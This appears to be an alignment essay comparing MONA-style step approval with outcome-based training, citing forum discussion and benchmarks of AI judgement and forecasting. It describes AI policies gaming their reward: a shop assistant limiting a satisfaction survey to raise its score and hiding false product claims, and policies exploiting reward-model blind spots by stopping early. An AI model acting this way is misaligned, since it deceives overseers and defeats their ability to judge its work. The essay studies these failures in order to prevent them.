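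Here the bad plan looks better in hindsight, because restricting the survey inflates the survey score by 1.6 points, while better advice adds only 0.8. The later steps get worse as well. A false claim about a television no longer lowers the assistant's score, since a customer who discovers it and returns the set never receives the survey. A manager who reads the proposal beforehand can see, without any special foresight, that leaving out dissatisfied customers won't make them more satisfied. The assistant might still persuade her, perhaps by arguing that people who return goods already have enough paperwork, but it has to do so openly, in a single proposal that she can examine.

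A fixed answer key in mathematics resembles the television in its box, although a step that only looks promising can still fool a reader.

### Would training only teach the policy to please?

A policy rewarded for impressing a judge might, with enough training, learn to do only that. A reader raised this concern in a comment on the MONA post, imagining an assistant that takes a trillion small actions on a computer. For each action, two models debate whether it is good and a third decides, using 10,000 tokens. The reader worried that such a long run would produce actions that look good to the judges but accomplish nothing.

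Rohin Shah answered that it depends on the kind of failure. He saw no particular reason why a system weaker than people would hack its judge. In his restaurant-booking example, the steps are small and the overseer sees the history, so she can correct a wrong click at the next step and is unlikely to repeat the same mistake immediately. He thought an ordinary human overseer would be enough, without any debate, but did not claim that the assistant would match one trained on outcomes.

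Correction at the next step works well for lapses of attention but less well for a lasting blind spot, because an overseer who overrates a certain kind of step will overrate it every time. The hacked PRMs had blind spots of this kind, and their policies learned to exploit them within a few hundred updates. Several of those policies wrote one harmless sentence and stopped, leaving no next step at which to make a correction. An overseer would have to treat stopping as an action and mark it down when the work is unfinished.

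Caleb Biddulph, another co-author of MONA, proposed a debate for stronger systems and longer tasks, in which models argue over which next step is better and a person chooses. He wanted to keep a person involved as the models improve so that the policy cannot drift into steps that are obviously bad to a human reader, such as gibberish. The scheme assumes that a person helped by debaters is hard to fool. Biddulph thought it fairly safe for systems below superhuman level and for reasoning of up to about a million tokens. He acknowledged that beyond some point the person might become so confused that her choices no longer favor useful work.

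Biddulph's best argument is that the objection applies even more strongly to judging results. Someone has to judge those too, and he thought it clearly easier to win a person's approval for the end result of a task lasting weeks than for a single step. This is convincing when the result is something like a long report, which can look finished and be wrong, but less convincing when it is a number that a program can check.

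Another reader suggested comparing a policy trained on an AI overseer's approval with the overseer choosing each action itself. The trained policy might do what the overseer would have done anyway, learn actions that win approval but achieve nothing, or find useful actions that the overseer would not have thought of. The reply cited the MONA policy's improvement in both language tasks, which suggests the third possibility. But part of the reward in those tasks came from results, and in the programming task the overseer was also stronger than the policy, so the experiments do not yet show what a policy can learn from approval alone.

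### How well AI systems judge in advance

People cannot grade every step in a long training run, so models would have to provide most of the approval. Models have had mixed success at predicting what will happen.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. The labels came from experienced researchers who had read the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the test keeps only judgements in which they reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, guessing has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so 60% is only about two standard errors above chance.

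The labels record what researchers preferred, and nobody knows which projects would have succeeded. A model whose judgments differ from the labels could in principle be right. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the model used few tokens and could not search the web. The researchers and the model might both do better with more effort, and MONA allows the overseer to put in a great deal of effort.

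AI models look much better at forecasting public events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that their lead in summer 2026 was 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935), though four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the organization behind that forecasting test, gives a similar assessment. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records.

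One reason for the difference may be that forecasting questions have definite answers, often within months, so developers can find out which bots are good and improve them. The value of a research proposal rarely becomes that clear. Approving a step in a long project is probably more like judging proposals. Forecasting skill also helps an overseer only if she asks for the right forecast. If she asks which step will lead to the highest survey score, an accurate bot would recommend sending the survey to satisfied customers.

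Other tests suggest that models have trouble choosing research directions in advance. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far short on concrete approaches. Models do much better when they can see results as they go. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model designs an experiment, a coding agent runs it and reports back, and the model then designs the next one. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the best human attempts with less than half as much computing. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but the results fit Ngo's point that consequences are easier to recognize than to predict.

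Neither *TASTE* nor the Metaculus comparison tested approval as a training signal. The proposals and questions came from people who had no reason to deceive the models. A policy in training would keep trying new steps and repeat whichever ones its judge overrated. Even a judge as accurate as the best forecasters could therefore train a policy that exploits the judge's remaining mistakes.

### Using both

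Simulated hindsight already combines the two kinds of feedback. It is still a forecast, because nobody has seen the real consequences, but the model making it has not been given the policy's explanation. An overseer under MONA could similarly get the relevant facts, such as which televisions are 8K, from a separate model before reading the policy's explanation, and then mark the step herself. This would reduce the policy's influence on her beliefs without making her mark depend on how a simulated episode ends.

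An overseer can also use the result of an action to decide what to do next without changing the action's reward. In the discussion of the MONA post, one reader suggested letting the overseer look at the result and undo the action if it was a mistake. If the reward she gave before seeing the result stands, the policy gains nothing by making a bad result look good to her, at least for that step. But if undoing an action also lowers its reward, the reward becomes hindsight feedback, and the policy has the usual incentive to hide bad results.

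A riskier mixture would train the overseer a little on how tasks turn out. The reader who had proposed a weaker, trusted model as decision-maker defended this as a way to recover some of the ability that MONA gives up. The respondent agreed that it might be worth trying if MONA falls short without it, but wanted a better reason to trust such an overseer than that it had been trained only a little on outcomes.

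Developers can also keep outcomes out of training and use them only as an audit, as the programming exercise did with its held-out tests. A shop could train its assistant on a manager's approval and survey a random sample of all buyers, without using their answers in the assistant's reward. The survey would show whether the assistant is fooling the manager. It stays trustworthy only while the assistant cannot choose who takes part, and it becomes less independent if developers train many assistants and keep the one that scores best on the survey.
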